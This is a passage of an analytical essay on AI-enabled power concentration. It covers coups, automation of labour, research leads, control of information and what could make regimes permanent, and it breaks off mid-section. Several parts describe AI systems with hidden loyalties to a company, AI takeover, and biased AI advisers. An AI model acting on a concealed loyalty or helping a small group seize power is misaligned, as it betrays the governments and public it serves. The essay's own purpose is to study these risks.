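# AI-enabled power concentration as both an injustice and a catastrophe

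## Two ways of ranking AI harms, and a harm that matters on both

AI-enabled power concentration is the gathering of political, economic or military power into few hands with the help of AI. Rulers and companies have long gathered power, but they needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove much of that need. In the extreme case, a small group would disempower most people, and nobody could effectively contest or reverse the result.

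People who study the harms of AI disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Some rank them by who is being wronged today, others by how much the world could lose in an unlikely disaster. Extreme concentration of power through AI seems to matter on both rankings, which has led to hope that the two sides might disagree less than they think.

### Justice now, or the worst case first

The justice priority is the view that harms that wrong disadvantaged people now should get attention and money first. Suppose a city uses an automated scoring system to decide who gets disability benefits, and the system wrongly refuses people whose medical records have gaps. The claimants know what they have lost, and the city owes it to them. Everyone also knows roughly what would help: an audit, and an official with the authority to hear appeals. This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many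 people and many occasions.

A tail risk is an outcome of low or uncertain probability whose harm would be extremely large. The tail-risk priority is the view that reducing the chance of the largest possible losses should come first. Suppose an AI system could help a handful of people design a virus that kills 100 million. That may never happen, but someone who holds the tail-risk priority would fund tests for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models before funding fixes to the benefits office.

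Some invented numbers show why the two views send money to different places. A funder has one grant to give. In the benefits office it would certainly prevent 10,000 wrongful refusals. In biosecurity it would lower the probability of the pandemic by one in 100,000. To compare the two the funder needs a common unit, so let one refusal count for a hundredth of a death:

- Benefits office: 10,000 refusals × 0.01 = 100 deaths' worth of harm prevented
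- Biosecurity: 100,000,000 deaths × 1/100,000 = 1,000 deaths prevented, in expectation

Expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, favours biosecurity by ten to one. A defender of the justice priority can object to either input. The figure of a hundredth may be too low, because the city wrongs these people as well as leaving them poorer, and they were badly off to begin with. If the figure should be ten times higher, the two grants tie. The probability of one in 100,000 may also be a guess, since nobody has measured it. If it is really one in ten million, the biosecurity grant prevents only ten expected deaths and loses by ten to one. Some people would refuse to do the sum. They would point out that the biosecurity grant will almost certainly change nothing, while 10,000 people whom the city could list by name go without money it owes them.

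So the disagreement could be about moral weights or about probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some reason to suspect it is about probabilities. The study used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair split. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss) and on jobs, the pairs split mainly over forecasts and causes, and less over values. This evidence is only suggestive here, because the study compared optimists and pessimists about each risk separately rather than people who would divide a budget differently. Speakers also left about 42% of their value premises unstated, so the method had to infer them.

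The two priorities map loosely onto two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, though a researcher in either field can hold either priority. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on safety. Words about injustice, racial disparity and recourse distinguished the ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risk, technical bugs and backdoor attacks distinguished the safety papers. Part of the difference is historical. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, and much of its later direction to effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing such risk as a long-term moral priority. But many safety papers concern mundane matters such as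 unreliable benchmarks, and the two literatures have grown more alike over the years.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list the risks that each field studies, and parts of power concentration appear under both. The safety risks include AI-assisted coups, while the ethics risks include systems that "disproportionately benefit some groups rather than others." Nothing in the list connects the two, although a coup might well be the last step in a process that began with unequal benefits.

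### What counts as extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs (2026) give the fullest definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Building on the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Extreme power concentration requires three things. First, AI must help a single actor or a small group acquire power, for instance because only they can use the most capable models. Second, the actor or group must use that power to disempower a majority of people, whether through politics, the economy, force, or control over what people know and believe. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, or locked in, meaning that the power-holders can no longer be removed by the people under them, by rivals, or through succession.

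Much ordinary misrule falls outside this. A company that takes most of the profit from AI doesn't qualify while a legislature can still break it up. Nor does a dictatorship that watches its citizens with AI but collapses when the dictator dies. Present inequality is severe, but it also falls well short. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

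The requirement that the actor use its power is more debatable. Stead and Hobbs hold that concentrated power does harm when someone uses it against others. Their definition therefore excludes a ruler who could disempower everyone but has so far chosen not to. Philosophers who care about domination would say that living at that ruler's mercy is already an injustice.

The small group might sit in a government, a company, or both. A president whose army and police run on personally loyal AI systems no longer has to worry that the generals will refuse an order. A developer whose systems have become indispensable to governments and industries can dictate terms to them and ignore regulation. The profile from 80,000 Hours gives a fictional example of government and company working together. The US government, afraid of losing a race with China, puts all American AI development under a council of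 officials and laboratory executives. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and its AI advisers. Within a few years, without a coup, those advisers are steering every large decision in the company's favor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes another version, in which elections continue and voters grow richer, but a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

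A defence against one form of power concentration can make another more likely, so it matters which form one has in mind. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power, but may make it easier for officials to do so.

All of these differ from AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power for themselves. The difference is whose goals prevail. If an AI system with a hidden loyalty (a concealed disposition to serve someone other than the people it officially answers to) gives one executive control of a ministry, that is human power concentration. It would be takeover if the system seized the ministry to pursue aims that no human chose. 80,000 Hours, which ranks takeover as the most pressing problem, notes that some of the dynamics that would let misaligned systems seize power would also help the humans who control such systems.

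### The bridging claim

The bridging claim is that AI-enabled power concentration is one harm that both priorities give strong reason to prevent. As an argument it runs like this:

1. There is a real chance that AI will let a small group bring about extreme power concentration.
2. Extreme power concentration would wrong the people it disempowered.
3. The justice priority covers that wrong, either because the path to it already wrongs disadvantaged people or because the priority extends to wrongs that nobody has committed yet.
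4. The loss would be as large as the losses that concern the tail-risk priority.
5. People can act now to make it less likely.
6. Therefore both priorities give strong reason to prevent it.

Premise 3 looks the most open to objection. The justice priority, read strictly, favours people who suffer a wrong now, and a regime that might entrench itself in 2040 is not wronging anyone now. One reply is to show that today's inequalities are early stages of the same process, but this is an empirical claim and needs evidence. The other is to widen the priority to include future wrongs. But then the probability of those wrongs counts too, and we would have to weigh the claimants at the benefits office against possible future victims, which is the kind of calculation the justice priority was supposed to avoid.

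Premise 4 depends on what counts as a catastrophe, since entrenched control need not kill anybody. The conclusion is also modest, because having strong reason to prevent something doesn't necessarily make it the first funding priority. A funder can have strong reason to prevent ten things but only enough money for two.

Premise 1 has some support from a survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Power centralization ranked among the five most severe risks. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are (confidence interval 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When the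 experts each picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, and only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often.

The 18% is not the probability of extreme power concentration alone, because the category the experts rated also included the "unfair distribution of benefits" and so ranges from widening inequality to dictatorship. The threshold for catastrophe was also broad, and could be met by "authoritarian lock-in" or by a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that experts may have pictured different routes to the threshold. An expert worried about inequality and an expert worried about coups could both have given the category a high score. The result fits the bridging claim, but it would look much the same if each side had rated only the harm it already feared.

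People who accept the whole argument can still mean quite different things by it. On the weakest reading, people with either priority would count entrenched control as a disaster, whatever they think would cause it. They could still disagree about the likely cause and about what to fund. One person may expect entrenched control to grow out of police surveillance in poor neighbourhoods, and want a ban on facial recognition. Another may expect it to come from a sudden lead at a single laboratory, and want auditors inside that laboratory.

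A stronger reading is that the same cause produces both today's injustices and the tail risk. If nobody holds AI companies accountable, that might explain both a biased hiring tool and a foreign intelligence service's theft of a badly guarded model. But the best remedy for the hiring tool may be a right of appeal, while the best remedy for the theft is better security, and spending money on appeals does not improve security.

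Another claim is that the priorities share a remedy. A joint measure is a policy that reduces present injustice and also lowers the chance of entrenched control. People can support it while disagreeing about nearly everything else, which makes it attractive in practice but also fragile, because they agree only on that measure. The argument about what to fund next resumes once a legislature has passed it.

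The conflict would end only if both sides were trying to prevent the same outcome, agreed on what causes it, and wanted to fund the same things.

### Earlier attempts to unite the two sides

Proposals to reconcile the two sides came before the idea that a shared concern about power might unite them. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a "presentist" and a "futurist" faction and proposed that they make peace around their common interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued against treating the two sets of issues as disconnected. They suggested that policies and collaborations built now, on matters such as privacy and algorithmic bias, could affect later outcomes, and that researchers on present problems could use the other side's forecasting. Their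 argument is that each side has something to offer the other, which doesn't require them to fear the same harm.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Someone can care about the far-off effects of quite ordinary systems, but the labels make that possibility easy to miss. Their example was whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Such a harm could interest both sides, but they raised it as a neglected research question and did not try to answer it.

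Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed a remedy borrowed from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly argues that many of the regulations that would reduce present harms are also first steps towards governing more advanced systems. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish judgements about how serious a particular risk is from the politics of risk. In their terms, an incompletely theorized agreement belongs to the politics, because it can get a law passed without changing anyone's estimate of the risks.

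The boldest version is *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 March 2023 under the name Deogin. Deogin (2023) cites most of these earlier proposals and says that none goes as far. Deogin argues that all the major harms of AI have one root, the power of AI companies "to make unilateral decisions that affect large swathes of humanity without any oversight". On this view, it makes no difference whether today's models are crude text predictors or nearly superintelligent, because the same few companies impose the danger either way. Both communities should therefore want to slow or halt research towards more powerful systems, using competition law, liability and the courts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have since raised a related but more cautious idea, asking whether present algorithmic bias and a future loss of control could be points on one continuum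 of power asymmetry. They leave the question open.

Deogin's remedy suits people who already believe that the overall danger is too high. Someone who worries only about biased decisions could reasonably prefer audits and appeals, which sacrifice far less than stopping a field of research. Deogin's diagnosis also puts nearly all the blame on companies, which is a serious omission for anyone concerned with entrenched control. A security ministry that builds its own surveillance system can become dangerous without an unaccountable company, and bringing every AI company under control might make the ministry stronger.

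## How AI could shift power from many people to a few

Governments depend on many people, including workers who earn taxable income, officials who collect the taxes, and police who are willing to act against anyone who won't pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections or consumer choice to keep governments and economies responsive to ordinary people. It is hard to be sure, because no society has ever run without human labour.

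AI could make powerful people less dependent on everyone else by replacing workers, as well as the soldiers and officials who carry out orders. Power could also concentrate if one developer or state got so far ahead in AI research that nobody could compete with it, or if whoever controls AI advisers and media kept other people from seeing what is happening and organising against it.

### Work and income

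AI could concentrate power by replacing workers. If AI systems can do most paid jobs more cheaply than people, then once one firm in an industry uses them, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Income that used to go to workers would then go to whoever owns the systems.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century when they wrote. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. If wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what most people want.

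Wages might rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. A few years of rising wages would therefore fit the theory about as well as falling wages would, which makes the theory hard to test early.

Workers would lose bargaining power as well as income, because a strike only works if the employer needs the strikers. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes labour as a valuable good that nobody can seize. Imprisoning an engineer, for example, doesn't give a government her skills. Almost everyone has some labour to withhold, whereas far fewer people own shares or data centres.

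Taxes on wages give people a similar hold over the state. A government that depends on them has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. That reason would weaken if it depended on taxes from a few AI companies instead. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, a country that depends largely on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so the precedent isn't decisive. But Norway already had strong institutions when the money arrived, and its citizens went on working and paying tax.

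Hadshar adds that AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants 100,000 more workers today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take the job, and manage an organisation so large that extra staff begin to get in one another's way. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of an AI system. Their labour would bring in more wealth, which could be spent on more labour, and this cycle would run faster than it does now.

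The first step is open to doubt. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) see total automation as one of several directions AI could take, and consider some of the most ambitious attempts at it "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. They would prefer more research on systems that make teams of people more capable. But they also think economic incentives partly explain why research leans towards automation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those incentives to drive the change.

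Employers may also take decades to use what AI can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will have time to shape AI's effects. Those effects could still be large, since electricity and the internet also count as normal technologies in this sense.

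By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their capabilities have progressed rapidly, but we can't infer from that how soon a hospital or a tax office will reorganise itself around them, so the argument that adoption will be slow is still reasonable. Slow adoption would mostly delay workers' loss of leverage, though, rather than prevent it. If the loss took thirty years, workers would have longer to win something in exchange.

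They might win redistribution. A government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. I would put the point less strongly if voters still controlled the state, but the other routes call that control into question.

Complete automation might weaken most people, but it would not by itself put a few people in charge. Fierce competition could pass most of the gains to customers, and pension funds could own much of the rest.

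### Coercion and administration

A president who wants to cancel an election today needs people to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues point to two restraints this creates: a government can't do too much harm to the communities its soldiers and police come from, and the soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. AI systems that replaced soldiers, police, clerks and judges would remove both restraints.

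Some invented numbers show why the size of the group matters. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of fifty people and fails if even one of them refuses. Each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

- Fifty people needed: 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, so all comply about 0.5% of the time
- Five people needed: 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so all comply about 59% of the time

If AI did the work of the other forty-five people, the order's chance of being carried out would rise from almost zero to more than half, even though nobody had become more willing to obey.

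But people in a coup don't decide independently. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what they expect the others to do. A coup succeeds when enough of them believe it already has. A minority of an army can therefore win even if most soldiers prefer the government, because those soldiers may not know they are the majority and it is dangerous to ask.

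This changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that everyone comes to believe the plot has succeeded and complies, and a 20% chance that the belief doesn't take hold and each person independently complies with probability 0.5. On average, each person still complies 90% of the time. But all fifty now comply about 80% of the time, compared with about 81% for a group of five, so replacing forty-five people with machines barely helps the plotter.

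So the first calculation overstates both how well large numbers protected people in the past and how much a plotter gains by needing fewer people. If coups work as Singh describes, AI matters more because it changes what people expect. They have much less to guess about when everybody knows that an automated force will obey one person. Copies of a single AI model also make decisions that are far from independent, since fifty copies given the same order will probably all do the same thing. This would help a plotter if the model obeys, but ruin the plot if its developers have trained it to refuse.

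Automation could also help coup leaders stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. The officers could not run the country without the cooperation of people who disliked their rule. With sufficiently capable AI, they might have replaced those people.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, the 2025 report that Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. It covers heads of state and company executives as well as generals. Davidson thinks military coups are very rare in mature democracies but is more worried about executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one by one, so there may be no single day when the coup happens. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades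 in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

An executive coup depends partly on whether the leader can outmanoeuvre the courts, legislators and officials who resist. If the leader's side has much better AI, it has better strategic advice and more capacity to act on it. The leader also needs fewer human supporters. At present those supporters have consciences, so a leader has to offer them some respectable justification for each step, which limits how brazen the steps can be. AI systems that simply followed instructions would need no justification.

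Davidson's most extreme case is a robot army. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president who wanted their help in a coup would probably not get it. But a robot's loyalty would depend on how it was designed, and current law might allow the military to buy robots that simply obey the commander in chief.

A company could exploit the same dependence by selling a government AI systems that are secretly loyal to the company. The government might not find out until the systems disobeyed it. Davidson thinks a small share of disloyal systems might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, which is again Singh's point about minorities.

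The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that a ruler could do without people to this extent. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They regard large language models as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, reorganises relationships among people. They expect imperfect machines and imperfect institutions to collide in messy ways. This suggests that our president would still need people to supply the machines with records, repair them, and notice their mistakes, and that any of these people could obstruct the work.

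That seems right about any system likely to exist soon, and no state in 2026 has an army that could fight without soldiers. It is less reassuring about the long run, because a ruler who still needs some people can become more dangerous by needing fewer of them. A few hundred well-paid technicians are easier to select and watch than a few hundred thousand conscripts, and they have fewer relatives among the protesters.

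### A lead in AI research

Both of these routes assume that one group has capable AI and its opponents don't, which a lead in research could explain. If a developer's AI systems can do AI research as well as its human staff, they can produce better systems, which then do better research. This feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, could put the first developer to reach that point far ahead of the rest.

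The usual reply is that other developers are close behind, but how much protection this gives depends on how fast AI is advancing. In late 2026 several companies compete at the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind them. Suppose a follower reaches every milestone six months after the leader. If automated research made both of them ten times faster and the follower were still six months late, the gap between them would grow from six months of progress at today's pace to five years.

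A company or country that leads in AI would still have to turn its lead into power over others. 80,000 Hours describes one way this could happen, in which a leader with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI outgrows everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader begins with 1% of the world's output and grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would have half of world output after about twelve years and 99% after about twenty-four. Even at that astonishing growth rate, the plan would take decades. Throughout that time, the leader would have to stop others from copying its technology, and a company would also have to prevent its government from taxing or nationalising it. The leader's trading partners would probably grow faster too. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such complications make the scenario less likely.

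A large enough lead in AI might shift power faster than that. The leader could find weaknesses in computer systems that nobody else could defend against, or give its own side much better strategic advice. It could also become the only acceptable supplier of AI to governments, which would let it give their AI systems the hidden loyalties that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes.

Whether any developer can get so far ahead depends on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a first test of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor et al. agree that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they think the difference between those tasks and open-ended research is growing.

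The test is good evidence that the agents it used couldn't replace researchers, but weaker evidence about how soon later agents will. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Much AI research may also be easier to verify than a free-standing paper, because researchers can measure whether a new training method reaches the same performance with less computing. A laboratory could automate that part first and leave the choice of questions to people. This would speed up progress without a full feedback loop, though no one knows how large a lead it would give the laboratory.

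Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the framework of AI as normal technology is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But a group with a large lead might not need to automate the economy to win a political struggle.

Open-weight models have two further limits as a protection against concentrated power. Leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release, so comparing public models understates how far open models lag behind the best ones. A model's usefulness also depends on how much computing power is available to run it. If a small opposition party and a large company had the same model, the company could run a million copies and the party perhaps a hundred. Open models make the technology much harder to monopolise,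 but they don't give everyone an equally large AI workforce.

Slow adoption can even make this route more dangerous. If most organisations take years to use new AI well, early adopters will be the only ones with large AI workforces for longer. Hadshar expects lags in deployment, as well as gaps in capability, to leave a small set of actors with much bigger workforces than everyone else. Slow adoption would protect workers for a time, but it could also weaken the institutions meant to restrain early adopters.

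### Control of information

People who still have leverage need to know when to use it and that others will use it too. This is why information matters so much in Singh's account of coups. A coup can succeed against an army that opposes it if the soldiers don't know that their fellow soldiers oppose it too. A public that opposes the concentration of power could fail to stop it for the same reason.

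The public could come to understand the world less well if people rely on AI that a few companies or officials control. 80,000 Hours suggests several ways this could happen. Developers might keep their best systems secret. Events might move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. AI advisers might give advice that favours their makers, which could happen by accident if nobody considered how the training might skew it. Or someone might run a deliberate campaign, with a tailored argument and offer for each legislator.

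In Hadshar's scenario where elections continue but oligarchs hold the real power, political parties automate much of their candidate selection with biased systems from large technology companies. As a result, the selected candidates are those who approve of these companies. Voters still choose freely among the candidates on the ballot, but most never learn why those candidates were selected.

Whoever controls an AI adviser could mislead people in ways that are harder to challenge than a false newspaper story or television broadcast. People who hear the same false broadcast can compare notes, and an expert can publicly correct it. Because an AI adviser answers each person separately, the bias could vary from one user to the next, leaving no common text for anyone to criticise.

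It isn't clear how well such persuasion would work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people's defences may already be quite good, and that AI may not add much to what human persuaders can do. Opponents could also use their own AI to counter an open campaign.

Hidden bias in an AI adviser could do damage even if it didn't change what people want. The adviser could keep them from learning that an official had taken a new power, particularly if they had never heard of that power and had no reason to ask about it.

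Competition gives some protection here too, because users can consult rival advisers and journalists have reason to expose any that lie. The protection would be weaker if all the advisers served the same interest, such as lighter regulation of AI companies. 80,000 Hours regards this dynamic as the least studied of those it describes and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration alone. That seems fair, since its main effect would be to disable opposition to one of the others.

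### Seizure and drift

*AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both start from the possibility that AI will do the work that powerful people now need others to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes someone deliberately seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process in which people in general can lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone wanting that result, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its user asked. For example, a company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, a ministry automates its analysis because a rival state might do it first, and a lonely person confides in a chatbot because it is more patient than their friends.

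Kulveit and colleagues think that these three systems would make one another worse. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for it and advertise it, and the political support they win helps them automate more. This could weaken the usual checks, in which the state restrains companies and public opinion restrains the state. People who tried to resist would have to do so in several places at once.

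We have better evidence about coups than about drift. Political scientists can compare many successful and failed coups and ask what a new technology would change. For drift, we have partial analogies, such as oil states, and a theory about a condition that has never existed. We should therefore be less confident about how drift would happen, but this doesn't make it less likely.

Drift also depends more on continued progress in AI than a coup does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques several gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped while people were still essential for a fifth of all work, those people would keep some power to bargain and strike. A coup needs AI that is good enough for particular tasks at one moment, so progress might stop too late to prevent it.

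Drift may not concentrate power in human hands at all. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems end up with most of the influence, and that even wealthy owners can't follow what the economy is doing. That outcome would fall outside Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration. Drift leads to extreme power concentration only if a few people keep control of AI systems after everyone else has lost it, and then use that control.

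The two processes could easily combine. Hadshar expects a messy mixture in which some people grow very rich, the public loses track of events, and smaller seizures of power occur in several organisations. Years of drift would make a seizure easier, because fewer people would have the means to resist. They would also make it more tempting, because a state that collects most of its revenue from AI, pays most of its citizens' incomes and polices them with machines would be a much bigger prize than any government today.

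### Reasons to doubt that power will concentrate

AI could also spread power. 80,000 Hours notes that consumers may get access to steadily better models, which could narrow differences in what people can do. AI might make direct democracy more practical by combining the preferences of millions of people, and help citizens see what their governments are doing. Those who already have power, including voters and the press, will not want to lose it to newcomers. Someone planning a coup also has to trust the AI that carries it out, and may hesitate if it could act against them.

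Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They allow for very large effects, calling advanced AI transformative and taking recursive self-improvement seriously enough to study it. For people worried about concentrated power, their position is reassuring mainly about the speed of change and access to models.

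The two camps may not disagree much about the AI of 2026. Hadshar says that if capabilities stayed at their present level for ever, she would expect only moderate power concentration, within the historical range. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the drawbacks of normal technology, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. Most of the disagreement about extreme concentration is therefore about what future systems will be able to do. Someone sceptical about those systems can still think that AI will make companies too powerful.

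Another problem for the sceptical view is that it relies on institutions to slow things down, and in an executive coup the leader attacks those institutions. Courts, professional bodies and procurement rules may well delay the use of AI in government for decades if everyone leaves them in place, but a leader who has filled the courts with loyalists can also rewrite the procurement rules. The argument that adoption will be slow is therefore stronger for an economy, where many separate organisations each have to decide to change, than for a government in which one person can give the order.

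## What could make such control permanent

Most people in history have lived under governments they could not vote out, and nearly all of those governments eventually fell. If AI-backed rulers would fall in much the same way, extreme power concentration would be a terrible injustice but perhaps not a loss on the scale that concerns the tail-risk priority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual ways of correcting concentrated power would fail.

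Permanence is easier to think about as a matter of degree. Suppose a regime has the same chance of ending every year, however old it is. Its average lifetime is 1 divided by that chance, and we get its chance of surviving a century by multiplying its chance of surviving one year by itself a hundred times:

- 3% a year: about 33 years on average, and 0.97^100 ≈ 5% chance of surviving a century
- 0.1% a year: 1,000 years on average, and 0.999^100 ≈ 90% chance of surviving a century

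The 3% is invented but realistic. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that ruled for a combined 4,587 years between 1946 and 2010. If all of them had ended in that period, regimes would have ended at a rate of about 6% a year. Some were still in power in 2010, so the true rate was lower.

Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the rules that decide which group leaders come from and who can influence them. A regime can therefore outlive several rulers, and a country can remain autocratic through several regimes. In Iran, for example, the monarchy fell in 1979 and clerics replaced it with another autocracy. More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to a new autocracy. A country can thus go a century without freedom even if none of its rulers was entrenched.

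### How past regimes ended

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign enemies, internal resistance (defection by the ruler's allies as well as popular revolt) and failed successions. Regimes have also suffered from economic failure and from changes in their leaders' beliefs. AI might remove some of these dangers but not others.

A ruler's death is certain, but it rarely brings down the regime. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime survived the following year in 87% of cases. An interviewee in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) puts the figure at around 80% even for personalist dictatorships, in which one person holds most of the power. These figures partly reflect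 selection, because autocrats who die in office are often those nobody could remove. Still, they suggest that an AI system able to carry out a dead ruler's wishes would not, by itself, make regimes last much longer.

Defection and revolt look more important. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* (2022) examined how autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years left office after the Cold War. Death accounted for 31% of exits, revolts for 24% and coups for 10%. Revolts often depend on defection too, since they typically involve security forces refusing to protect the ruler once huge crowds are on the streets. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the army and police don't have to seize power themselves, because they can let someone else do it.

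AI that replaced soldiers and police would make both coups and revolts less likely. This may be the largest effect AI could have on how long regimes last. But it requires AI that can run a whole security service, which no government has.

Surveillance can work with much less capable AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across different types of government and found that the features which enable repression, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, don't depend on advanced or even accurate AI. A fairly crude system can help police arrest organisers before a crowd gathers. The argument that AI makes revolt harder is therefore better supported than any of the other arguments, though a harder revolt may still succeed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that long-serving rulers surround themselves with yes-men, lose touch with the public and make mistakes. AI monitoring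 could show these rulers what people really think, unless their AI advisers also became sycophantic.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A regime would have to dominate the world to remove this danger completely. No state has come close; even the British Empire at its peak held only about a quarter of the world's land and people. A large lead in AI might make domination possible, but that assumes a lot. Deterring an invasion is much easier, and nuclear weapons already help. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without dominating other countries.

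Economic failure is harder to assess. Geddes and colleagues criticise earlier research for concluding that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships, because it counted only transitions to democracy and missed crises that replaced one dictatorship with another. An AI workforce could help a regime survive a crisis by keeping factories and tax offices running when people refused to work. But most regimes would depend on foreigners to replace their AI hardware, since Stead and Hobbs note that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

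Changes in belief affect a regime slowly, often from within. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet Communist Party and then loosened its control, and the Soviet Union collapsed a few years later. A regime could try to prevent such changes by having AI systems with fixed goals make its decisions. Nobody knows whether that would work, but preventing such changes may matter most over very long periods, since a regime that lasts for centuries must pass through dozens of generations of leaders.

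If each of the six dangers contributed half a percentage point to the yearly 3% risk, removing three would raise a regime's chance of surviving a century from 5% to about 22%. Removing five would raise it to 61%, and the regime would last 200 years on average. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1% would require removing five dangers and most of the sixth. In reality the dangers overlap, so a regime that no longer feared defection would also have less to fear from revolt. But the calculation suggests that AI would have to help with nearly all of the dangers before a regime could expect to last a thousand years.

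### Caplan's two conditions

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known analysis of this question before modern AI existed. *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concerns governments that tried to remake human nature, such as Stalin's and Mao's. In extracts he published in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan asks whether these regimes' short lives were inherent or accidental. If they were accidental, later totalitarians could learn to avoid their mistakes.

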